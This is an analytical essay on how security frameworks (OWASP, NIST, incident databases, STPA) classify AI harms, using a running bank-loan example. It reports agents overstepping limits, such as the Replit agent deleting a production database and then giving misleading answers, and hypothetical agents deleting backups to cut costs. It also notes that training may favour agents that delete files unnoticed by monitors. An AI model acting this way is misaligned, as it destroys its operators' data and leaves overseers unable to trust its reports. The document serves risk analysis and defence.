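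Microsoft published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario report in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that it cites OWASP's guide. Microsoft's 2019 list had separated intentional failures from unintentional ones. The 2025 taxonomy instead separates security failures, which damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. Giving some users worse service without instructions to do so is a safety failure, and so would be the loan agent's refusal of whole postcodes. An agent's own error can therefore be a security failure if it destroys data, and unfair treatment can be listed without counting as a security failure.

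### What counts as a rogue agent

The last entry in OWASP's (2025) Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published on 9 December, is Rogue Agents (ASI10). The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author sat on the list's review board, quotes OWASP's definition: "Malicious or compromised AI agents that deviate from their intended function or authorized scope". The definition also describes these agents as acting "harmfully, deceptively, or parasitically" among other agents or people.

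Taken literally, this wording leaves out an uncompromised agent that takes a bad shortcut, unless "malicious" is read very loosely. Published summaries disagree on whether the entry covers such agents. Auth0, which sells identity software, mentions only compromised agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* refers to "compromised or misaligned agents", while *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) calls the entry "rogue agent misalignment". *OWASP ASI10 Explained*, by the security auditing firm Zealynx, treats it as the list's general entry for misalignment and applies it to agents that are "not merely tricked by outside input".

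*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the people who wrote the list, uses both descriptions. It calls rogue agents "compromised or malicious" on an overview marked as a release candidate and "misaligned or compromised" on a later slide. The announcement by Sotiropoulos and colleagues sums up ASI10 as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Both sources cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database. Nobody had broken in. The agent had invented a maintenance task for itself, and afterwards it gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

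ASI10 therefore covers both compromised and misaligned agents, and its one-sentence definition is narrower than the entry as a whole. The entry's focus supports this reading. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's summary, says the entry is about "the loss of behavioral integrity once divergence begins", whatever started it. An intrusion may start the divergence, but the intrusion itself belongs under another heading, such as Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01). PointGuard's list of patterns includes reward hacking, which Microsoft had classed as an unintentional failure in 2019. Its scenarios include an agent tasked with minimising costs that deletes a company's backups.

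In the loan case, the attack is a goal hijack if somebody plants an instruction on a web page that makes the bank's agent refuse applicants from certain postcodes. If the agent keeps refusing them after the bank has removed the instruction, it has also become a rogue agent. If the agent discovers the postcode shortcut by itself, no goal hijack has occurred, and it is a rogue agent only if refusing whole postcodes falls outside the function the bank intended.

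The breadth of ASI10 makes incidents harder to count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, matches 451 records to OWASP's ten entries and allows more than one match per record. Its rule for ASI10 covers both agents that behave harmfully outside their authorised scope and "adversary-operated agent use". An agent that follows a criminal's instructions can therefore receive the same code as a bank's agent that disobeys the bank, so the ASI10 total cannot show how often an agent went wrong without an attacker.

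Other entries besides ASI10 can also apply without an attacker. Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) includes an agent that stays "within its authorized privileges" but uses a legitimate tool unsafely, which would also describe deleting the backups. Cascading Failures (ASI08) can begin with a hallucination. In Sotiropoulos's example, a company's detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and its other agents respond to the false alarm by helping to shut down services and isolate networks, which causes an outage.

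### NIST's request for information

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets aside risks that agents share with other software and names three that come from the models inside them:

1. Models may meet adversarial data, such as poisoned training records or instructions hidden in a web page.
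2. Models may contain backdoors that somebody placed there on purpose.
3. Models may endanger confidentiality, availability or integrity by their own behaviour, even though nobody has compromised them.

NIST's two examples of the third risk are specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of its objective but defeats the purpose, and the pursuit of misaligned objectives more generally.

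In NIST's third risk, misalignment is the cause, but the effect must still be a traditional security one. Suppose the bank tells an agent to cut its storage bill. The agent notices that backups take up most of the space and that nobody has opened them for a year, so it meets its target by deleting them. If a disk then fails, the bank cannot restore its lending records. Deleting the backups threatens availability from that moment, even if the disk never fails. If the agent had instead moved the bank's files to a cheaper supplier with a terrible environmental record, its behaviour might be just as far from what the bank wanted, but the third risk would not cover it.

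The damage can also fall on somebody else's system. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, which led to the country's first known autonomous AI hack, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). The request was innocuous, so there was no hostile user to find.

Ten months earlier, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, had used "Misaligned Outputs" to mean outputs that an attacker makes a model produce. The request instead uses "misaligned" for an uncompromised model whose own behaviour is the source of the danger. A security team that searched its records for "misaligned outputs" in the earlier sense would therefore find attacks, and could miss the deleted backups.

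The third risk departs less from NIST's older guidance, since SP 800-30 already counted faulty software as a source of threats. However, its definition of a threat relies heavily on the word "unauthorized", and a deletion might not qualify if the bank had given the agent permission to delete any file it classified as unnecessary. The 2026 wording avoids this problem because it does not mention authorisation.

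A request for information imposes no duties, and this one had a limited scope. NIST sought comments on agents that make lasting changes outside themselves, not general comments on chatbots or on people who misuse agents for cyberattacks. Other governments have been more cautious about calling behaviour a threat. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, covers "threats to and vulnerabilities within" agentic systems and treats "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour" as a separate subject.

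### Agents that are unreliable without being misaligned

Five researchers told NIST that its examples of the third risk were too narrow. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), they wrote that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat", because an agent may behave differently each time it receives the same task.

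The study tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures of reliability. The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions, then reworded instructions, changed data formats and introduced faults such as failed connections. The agents often coped with the faults but had trouble when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong, so they could not be relied on to ask for help. Larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones, apparently because they had more ways to approach a task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

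This is good evidence that a single successful test shows little about an agent. It is weaker evidence about security, because the reply gives no figures for how often the agents deleted data or revealed secrets. The newest models tested also date from late 2025, and later ones may be more consistent.

The researchers' example is an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuses it on the other two. They call this a security vulnerability because the agent enforces the airline's policy inconsistently. That may sound like an exaggeration, since no data have leaked and no system has failed. But suppose the customer is not entitled to a refund, each attempt has a 60% chance of success, and the agent does not remember earlier attempts. The chance of at least one approval in n attempts is

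1 − 0.4ⁿ

If an agent approves a claim 60% of the time, the chance of at least one approval is 84% after two attempts, about 94% after three and 99% after five. A dishonest customer can exploit this inconsistency by asking repeatedly. An honest customer who is entitled to the money and accepts the first answer has a 40% chance of losing it. The agent is unreliable and unfair to her, even though nobody has exploited it.

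Five runs are enough to expose the airline's agent, but rare failures are harder to catch. An agent that deletes a database in 1% of runs would get through five runs without deleting it about 95% of the time. A tester would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the deletion at least once. The researchers note that an ordinary accuracy score counts a deleted database and an answer in the wrong format as one failure each, and they recommend measuring severity separately.

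The reply borrows its methods from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers plan for failures that nobody caused on purpose. It cites an automotive standard, ISO/PAS 21448, for situations in which every component works as designed and the car is still unsafe. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, such a situation is a hazard. The Princeton University researchers call the equivalent in agents a "distinct class of security threat", which fit the request they were answering, since it was about security. Their strongest cases, such as deleted databases and exposed personal data, meet NIST's condition whether they are called hazards or threats. But if every inconsistent answer counted as a security threat, the term would cover most of what is wrong with AI agents, and a security team would have little reason to look at one failure before another.

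### Comparing an agent to an insider

Security specialists often compare misaligned agents to insiders, meaning employees or contractors who harm an organisation through access it gave them. Sotiropoulos advises teams to treat odd behaviour by agents "like insider threats". *Rogue agents*, a training course from the security company Snyk, warns of "AI insider threats at machine speed". The agent that deletes the bank's backups is a good test of the comparison, which depends on assumptions about access, motive, deterrence and intent.

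A dishonest administrator and the agent are most alike in their access. Neither has to break into the bank, so a firewall is no use against them. Their actions may also look ordinary in the logs, since deleting old files is part of the job. The usual precautions against insiders work here too. The bank can give the agent access only to the files it needs, require a second approval for deletions, and keep a copy that the agent cannot reach. If anything, the bank can restrict the agent more tightly than a person, because an agent does not resent having to ask permission for every step. These precautions are more important with an agent because it acts faster. An employee deleting backups might take all afternoon and be noticed, whereas PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds.

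Investigators who suspect an insider look for a motive, such as debts, grievances or contact with a competitor. The agent has none of these, and it deleted the backups because of the instruction the bank gave it. Scientific American makes the same point about a series of recent incidents, writing that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage". It quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who objects to describing an agent as "going rogue" when its developers built it to find software exploits: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The bank should therefore begin by examining the objective it wrote, which is easier than finding out what an employee secretly wants. This would not be enough if training had left the agent with a different goal that it kept hidden. PointGuard AI includes such agents under ASI10, and looking for a concealed motive makes more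 sense for them.

Deterrence hardly applies to the agent. Many employees who could steal from a bank don't, partly because they might lose their jobs or go to prison. The agent has no salary or liberty to lose. Developers can make deletions less likely by penalising them during training, but this changes how the agent tends to behave rather than threatening it with punishment. If the penalty applies only when a monitor notices the deletion, training may instead favour agents that delete files unnoticed. The bank should not count on restraining the agent, as it might a clerk, by warning that it records every action. It would do better to make deletions reversible for a few weeks.

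The assumption about intent is only partly wrong. US government definitions of an insider threat include people who do harm unwittingly, so the agent's lack of ill will does not rule out the comparison. But the agent differs from both a careless employee, who deletes backups by mistake, and a malicious one, who deletes them to hurt the bank. It deletes them deliberately, as a step in its plan, but not to hurt the bank. Training in careful file handling would not help, because the agent handled the files as it planned to.

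The Replit agent's misleading answers after it deleted a database may have had a simpler cause than an attempt at concealment, since models also give false answers when there is nothing to conceal. Similar answers from an employee would suggest guilt. Sotiropoulos puts "deceptive" in quotation marks and cites research that links hallucination to an emphasis on supplying answers. Whichever explanation is right, investigators should rely on logs that the agent cannot alter rather than on the agent's own account.

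Comparing AI agents to insiders is therefore useful for setting permissions and monitoring, but it is a poor guide to other means of prevention. Snyk acknowledges part of the problem, noting that agents lack the human cues that insider-threat programmes traditionally rely on. A bank that simply added its agents to such a programme would usefully limit their access, but it would also be watching for signs of discontent that agents don't show.

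### Harms that touch none of the three properties

An agent can seriously harm people while the bank's data stay secret, correct and available. In each of the cases below, the agent has permission to do its job and no attacker is involved.

| What the agent does | Property at risk | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes backups to cut the storage bill | Availability | The bank and its customers |
| Includes one applicant's salary in a letter to another | Confidentiality | The applicant |
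| Changes repayment records to reach a target for defaults | Integrity | The bank and its borrowers |
| Refuses everyone from certain postcodes | None | Creditworthy applicants |
| Recommends the most expensive loan to reach a sales target | None | Customers |
| Makes a series of permitted but disastrous trades | None | The bank |

The last row resembles a case that Snyk offers as a forerunner of rogue agents. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital updated its software but left one server running old code from 2003. The system began to trade in unintended ways and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The firm lost the money through ordinary trades that were valid, authorised and correctly recorded. Although one could call the outdated server a failure of integrity, an AI agent could lose as much while running up-to-date software.

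Some cases are harder to classify. In a fictional example from the same course, an agent that maintains a company's search index begins to favour documents that people open often. Few people read security warnings, so the warnings drop out of the results. The files are intact and anyone with the right address can open them, but employees who depend on the search will not find them. The warnings are still available if availability means that a document can be opened, but not if it means that somebody who needs it will find it. The course blames a poisoned document for the change, but an agent rewarded for clicks could arrive at the same ranking without one.

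In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA adopted a definition without this restriction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not the actions endanger information.

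Broadening the meaning of integrity would also bring the remaining harms into security. The phrase "behavioral integrity", which PointGuard AI and Snyk both use for ASI10, suggests that an agent loses its integrity when it stops behaving as intended. NIST's AI 100-2 comes close to this meaning, since it counts making a system perform badly at its task as an integrity violation. Every misaligned action would then damage integrity, and the condition in NIST's request would exclude nothing. The request refers readers to both AI 100-2 and SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls with a glossary, but does not specify which meaning applies. The narrower one seems more likely, because NIST would have had little reason to name the three properties if any unwanted behaviour were enough.

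The wider meaning would not reliably help the applicants anyway. The postcode rule would be a failure of behavioural integrity if the bank intended its agent to lend fairly. But if the bank had asked only for fewer defaults and was content with how the agent achieved them, the agent would be behaving as intended, and the same people would still have no loan.

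## What a search for attackers finds and what it misses

Searching for attackers is a good way to defend an AI system against people who adapt to its defences, and some of the resulting precautions also limit accidents. The method works badly when a system harms people while doing what its owner asked. Most incidents in one random sample of 200 had unintentional causes, and a well-documented case of racial bias in American health care would barely have appeared in the security catalogues. Safety engineers instead use hazard analysis, which starts from the harm and then looks for causes, so it can cover both attackers and accidents.

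### The argument for the security approach

The argument has three premises:

1. Opponents adapt, so a system's average performance is a poor guide to how it will perform against them.
2. Defenders can find openings before anyone has used them by mapping the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an adversary can put something into a system or get something out.
3. Some defences limit damage whatever caused it.

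If these claims are true, anyone who runs an AI system has good reason to look for ways it could be attacked, even if all its failures so far have been accidents.

Suppose the bank's assistant has a filter that stops it from revealing one customer's details to another, and the filter fails on one ordinary query in 100,000. Testers who send 10,000 ordinary queries have about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, and would need to send about 300,000 for a 95% chance. But if an odd phrase triggers the failure, an attacker who discovers the phrase can cause it every time. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a failure that happens by accident once in a million times.

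If attackers send a share *a* of all queries, the overall failure rate is

a + (1 − a)/100,000

If one query in 10,000 came from an attacker, a million queries would produce about 110 failures, only 10 of them accidental. The testers' figure would be right for ordinary customers, but the filter's failure rate in use would be about 11 times that figure.

Engineers therefore train models for two objectives. Let L(θ, x) be the loss, which measures how badly a model θ does on an input x, and let δ be a change an attacker can make to the input.

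Average case: choose θ to minimise the mean of L(θ, x)

Worst case: choose θ to minimise the mean of the largest L(θ, x + δ) over all allowed δ

Preparing for the worst case can make ordinary performance worse. Suppose the bank could switch to a hardened filter that stops 95% of attacks but fails on one ordinary query in 1,000.

| Share of queries from attackers | Failures per million, original filter | Failures per million, hardened filter |
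|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 110 | 1,005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,049 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,010 | 1,490 |

The hardened filter is better only if attackers send more than about one query in 960. The bank does not know the attackers' share in advance, and that share could jump overnight if somebody published the phrase. This uncertainty is a strong reason to plan for the worst case when a failure would be serious.

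The same reasoning explains why security researchers care about jailbreaks that do little damage. Critics point out that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb may be naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the answer is useless. Researchers who learn to protect safeguards on weak models will be better prepared for stronger ones.

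Worst-case reasoning is less useful for fairness because unfairness shows up in average outcomes. Any loan model will wrongly refuse somebody, so the worst outcome for a single applicant is the same under a fair model as under an unfair one.

The bank can map its attack surface before the first customer applies. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, offers a list that would help (Khlaaf, 2023). It covers data, the model, the software it runs on, its interfaces, and the way people deploy and maintain it. Using this list, a security team might notice that too many people can edit repayment records, and restrict access before anyone adds false defaults. The team would have no reason to question the skewed records, because loan officers entered them through the proper channel.

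Limiting permissions is the best example of a defence that works whatever the cause, since it would protect the bank's backups from both an intruder and the bank's own agent. But the bank cannot take away the agent's permission to refuse loans, because that is part of its job. The premise holds for some defences and some harms, but mostly not for unfair refusals.

### What incident records suggest

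The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses, had more than 1,200 entries by late 2025. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from the research centre CSET, Hoffmann (2025) used the database to study how AI systems harm people. CSET had already analysed more than 200 incidents, tracing the "chain of harm" from a system's behaviour to the damage. Hoffmann looked for recurring patterns in these chains and found six mechanisms.

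| Mechanism | Who intends the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer and usually the user | Apps for making fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse | The user | State-sponsored hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems | The attacker | Users evading ChatGPT's safeguards to produce violent content |
| AI failures | Nobody | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated home care for disabled people |
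| Failures of human oversight | Nobody | Reviewers who trusted a voice recognition system that flagged 97% of language tests as suspicious |
| Integration harm | Nobody | A Starbucks scheduling system that left staff with unpredictable hours |

Integration harm is the hardest for a security team to notice, because the system works as intended and nobody attacks or misuses it. Starbucks's scheduling system matched shifts to expected customer numbers, which saved the company money but made it difficult for employees to plan their lives. A security team would probably also miss harm by design, which is intentional, because the team works for the people who intend it.

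Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the mechanisms fitted newer cases. AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and biased output, contributed to 89 of them. Another 48 were either misuse or harm by design, but there was too little information about the systems to tell which. Most incidents had unintentional causes. More than one mechanism can contribute to an incident, so the counts do not add up to 200.

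With a sample of this size, chance could move the share of AI failures (44.5%) by about seven percentage points in either direction. Two other sources of error could matter more. Hoffmann treated borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent, which raises the unintentional total. The database also depends on journalism, so it favours striking stories and may include too few integration harms. Like OWASP's incident data, the counts cannot show how many attacks failed because somebody had prepared for them. Most of the attacks on AI systems in the database were experiments that hurt nobody.

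The evidence is good enough to conclude that a list of attacks does not cover most of what goes wrong, but it does not settle how a bank should divide its budget, because a rare attack could cost more than many common errors. Hoffmann recommends a mixture of measures, noting that security practices may reduce misuse and attacks but "do nothing to address integration harms".

### The health-care algorithm

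American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

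The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to receive the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The bias came from the label, the quantity the algorithm learned to predict. Race was not an input. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted medical costs. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health-care system.

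The algorithm was built to predict costs, and it did so with almost no racial bias. At the median score, for example, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. A tester who compared its predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong.

To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms to predict different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the label nearly doubled their share but left it well below 46.5%.

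Human oversight made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The company then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as costs. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, though NIHCM, an American health research foundation, puts the reduction at 84%.

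Nobody had broken in, altered a record or misled the model. The table shows how the security catalogues would have applied to the case if the hospital had consulted them, though most did not yet exist when the study came out.

| Catalogue | Likely record |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's failure list, 2019 | Perhaps reward hacking, since the stated objective differed from the true one |
| MITRE ATLAS | Nothing, because there was no adversary |
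| NIST AI 100-2 | Nothing, because nobody attacked the model |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Probably nothing, because the standard mostly covers attacks |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Nothing, because the algorithm was not a language model |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Possibly a bias failure, if testers compared patients' health as well as their costs |
| CVE | Nothing, because there was no security impact |
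| AVID | An ethical failure under the original taxonomy, but outside its scope since 2026 |

Microsoft's list comes closest of the attack catalogues because half of its purpose was to cover accidents, but the match is loose, since an algorithm that predicts costs does not pursue a reward. If an outsider had lowered the recorded costs of Black patients, the patients would have lost the same help, but several of these catalogues would have described the attack in detail.

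Checking the data could have revealed the problem without any theory about attackers. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a measure called AEquity on the choice between costs and illness as the label, and a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the less biased one. Someone still had to suspect that the label mattered and have a better one available.

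### Whose losses a threat model counts

The hospital had lost nothing that a threat model would normally list. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes security in terms of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. Its examples of assets include the model, its training data, the computers it runs on, intellectual property and the critical functions the AI performs. These mostly belong to the organisation that runs the system. A patient who misses out on a nurse is not an asset in this sense, and her records may be safe.

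According to Khlaaf, security aims to protect a system from its environment, whereas safety aims to protect the environment from the system. She concludes that threat modeling is unsuited to measuring the harms an AI system may cause. She also criticises a proposal to rank such harms with DREAD, a method for scoring security threats, because DREAD scores are subjective and rate individual vulnerabilities rather than the design of a system.

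A security team can protect applicants as well as the bank, but this depends on whether the bank puts the applicants' interests on its list of things to protect. Keeping salaries secret already helps both, and the bank could add "lends fairly" to the functions it wants to protect.

Legal liability may add to this imbalance. Qi and colleagues note that an American company with no safeguards could be liable when its model fails and harms somebody. If a company had followed best practice and a user got around its safeguards, the user's actions might break the causal link between the company and the harm. The law is unsettled, but a company could have a financial reason to look for an attacker after something goes wrong.

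### Hazard analysis on the loan case

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a form of hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed for complex systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. It treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) contrasts it with an older method in which engineers list how each component might fail and score the risk. STPA does not focus on component failures or their likelihood, so analysts can apply it to a system in which every part works. For the bank, it would have four steps:

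1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, gives "loss of fairness" as an example. The analysts then describe the hazards, or conditions that could lead to a loss. Here the hazard is that the bank refuses creditworthy members of one group more often than equally creditworthy members of others.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. Managers set targets, developers train the model, the model decides on applications, and loan officers can overrule it. The diagram also shows the feedback each of them receives, such as default rates and complaints.
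3. They look for unsafe control actions, meaning decisions or omissions that could bring about the hazard.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could happen, and turn the answers into requirements.

In the third step, the analysts consider several ways in which an action can be unsafe.

| Problem with the action | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Somebody fails to take it | A loan officer does not overrule a refusal that is plainly wrong |
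| Somebody takes it when they should not | The model refuses a creditworthy applicant because of her postcode |
| It comes too early or too late | Managers launch the model before anyone has compared refusals between groups |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The bank keeps a temporary lending restriction after the reason for it has gone |

The three versions of the loan case differ only in the fourth step. With the skewed records, feedback is missing because people the bank refuses never get the chance to repay. The bank could approve a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse, within limits it can afford, and see how many repay. With the poisoned records, the feedback is false, so the bank needs to restrict and log changes to the data. The agent's instructions left out part of what the bank should have wanted. The bank could forbid the use of postcodes, though it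 would also have to test for other proxies.

Analysts can start STPA without deciding whether an unfair refusal is a threat. The hazard is the same in all three versions, and an attacker is one possible cause. Unlike ISO/IEC Guide 51, STPA leaves the list of losses open, so the list can include unfair refusals.

STPA might also have exposed the health-care algorithm's bias. Analysts using it have to ask what each controller assumes about the process it controls, and the algorithm's scores were useful only if cost was a good measure of need. This is easy to say in hindsight, however, and an analyst who shared the industry's confidence in cost data might have accepted the assumption.

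### Trials of the method on AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems: a Dutch project to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project to control insulin doses for diabetics, and text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each system and found that STPA's four steps worked with some changes.

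One change was to let a component's role vary. The sepsis alert is supposed to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow it, the alert in effect controls them. Rismani and colleagues also widened the idea of a loss to include harms such as a patient's loss of privacy or an artist's loss of creativity, alongside deaths and poor performance.

Some of the causes Rismani and colleagues found would not appear in a catalogue of attacks. Developers often use data that another team collected years earlier, with no way to ask that team about problems. Users may misunderstand what a system can do. An update or a new use can also give a model abilities that its safeguards don't cover. The researchers regard this last cause as specific to AI, because analysts usually apply STPA to systems with fixed capabilities.

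Later work has focused on the danger that people will lose control of advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that STPA found causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and recommends it as a supplement to existing safeguards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a hazard can arise even when every AI in a system operates exactly as trained. It adds that badly timed actions may be especially hard to correct when an AI acts faster than the people supervising it, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) addresses growing capabilities by requiring that safeguards and oversight always "match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy level" of the deployed model.

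These studies are good evidence that analysts can use STPA on AI systems. They are weaker evidence that it prevents more harm than a careful fairness audit, because they demonstrate the method but don't compare results in practice. STPA also takes time, and a small company might not manage this much work for every product. Rismani met researchers every month for eight months for the insulin project, and she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people for the image tools.

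The results also depend on which stage of a system's life analysts examine. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that most earlier studies of machine learning considered only how a system operated after deployment. Such an analysis could easily have missed the choice of label in the health-care case, which the developers made much earlier.

Choosing which losses to list is the most serious difficulty. People agree that an aircraft should not crash, but they often disagree about which harms from AI are acceptable. For the sepsis alert, Rismani and colleagues listed injury to the babies, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and loss of privacy, but did not separately list the alert working less well for some groups of babies. If the bank listed only lost money and bad publicity, its hazard analysis would protect the bank much as a threat model does.

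### Whether to join safety and security

Qi and colleagues argue that efforts to manage AI risk must explicitly include both safety and security, partly because safety measures often fail without security. Safety training still reduces accidental harm even if a jailbreak can defeat it, so developers need to test it separately against ordinary users and attackers.

Qi and colleagues also worry that people will mean different things by "safety" and leave something out. Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security, which could cause misunderstandings in international talks. In one technical report on a language model, they found 299 uses of "safety" and only five of "security", none of them about AI security.

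Lin and colleagues emphasize the distinction more. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resilience against intentional attacks, and they place bias under safety. To explain why the two need different tools, they describe Alice sending Bob a message. If noise on the line might corrupt it, she can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. But an attacker can change the message and calculate a new checksum, so to protect against one she needs an authentication code that depends on a secret key.

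A defence against accidents may be useless against an attacker, but a security tool can sometimes protect against both. An authentication code, for example, also detects accidental noise. Neither kind of defence helps if Alice's message was wrong when she wrote it. The skewed loan records are like that message, because they reached the model exactly as the loan officers wrote them.

Khlaaf wants the methods kept distinct because a method built for one purpose can give false reassurance when used for another. For example, she thinks much of what AI companies call red teaming is stress testing, since it examines harmful output rather than an organisation's ability to resist an attack. But she does not want separate assessments. She treats a threat as one kind of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a threat model. In *We need a new way to measure AI security* (Trail of Bits, 2023), the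 security company Trail of Bits, then her employer, announced a service that combined the two sets of methods.

The papers disagree less than their arguments over terminology suggest. Lin and colleagues also call for unified risk management, and Qi and colleagues accept that safety and security have different aims and need different expertise. The papers differ over how to distinguish the two. Lin and colleagues mainly use intent, while Khlaaf uses the direction of the harm, and these tests give different results.

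| Case | By intent | By direction of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers' old habits skew the records | Safety | Safety |
| An outsider poisons the records | Security | Security for the tampering, safety for the refusals |
| The agent refuses whole postcodes | Safety | Safety |
| A flood destroys the bank's server | Not security | Security |
| The bank tells its assistant to steer some postcodes to costly loans | Neither | Safety |

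The flood matters to a security team that follows NIST's SP 800-30, which lists natural disasters as a source of threats. The last case exposes a more serious gap, because the bank intends the harm and nobody is attacking the system. Lin and colleagues' definitions therefore leave it out, as would any division into accidents and attacks. Khlaaf's definition covers it because she counts harm from a system that does what its owner intended. For the same reason, she objects to treating safety as whether a system does what people wanted.

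Sources also disagree about whether a safety assessment should include the security assessment or the reverse. Khlaaf puts threat models inside safety assessments, while Qi and colleagues mention a definition from the security community that makes AI security the larger subject. Khlaaf's arrangement seems better for harms like unfair lending. Analysts who start with the applicants who were refused loans can consider both an attacker and skewed records as possible causes, but they have no step for considering the records if they start with the attacker.

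An assessment led by safety engineers may neglect attackers. American medical device manufacturers already had to follow a risk management framework for safety, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and a law passed in 2022 required them to do so. A bank that adopted hazard analysis would likewise need to require a threat model as part of it, and give the work to people who know how attackers behave.

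## Why security bodies took these subjects on, and why some later dropped fairness

Security bodies already had ways to report, number and repair flaws, which is the best documented reason why they added harmful output, false information and misaligned agents to their catalogues. Sociologists' theories about professions, security and classification offer further explanations, but these depend more on interpretation. In 2025 the British and American governments moved away from fairness. Britain's AI institute announced that it would not focus on bias, and the White House told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Neither decision came from a standards committee, and NIST seems not to have published a revised framework by early December 2026.

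### Who writes the documents, and who pays

| Body | Who writes | Who pays | Whom the documents name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Volunteers, some from security companies | Members, donors and sponsors | Contributors and sponsors |
| MITRE | Staff, with outside contributors | Mostly the US government, through contracts | Some contributors and partner companies |
| NIST | Staff, often with outside co-authors | The US government | Authors and their employers |
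| ISO/IEC | Experts sent by national bodies | Members' fees and sales of standards; employers usually cover the experts' time | The committee, not the individuals |

Five people wrote the November 2026 draft of NIST's taxonomy of attacks. Two work at NIST, and the others work at Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices (Vassilev et al.). None of the five works for a group that represents borrowers, patients or other people whom AI systems judge. This may be one reason the taxonomy starts from attackers, though a list of employers is poor evidence of anyone's views.

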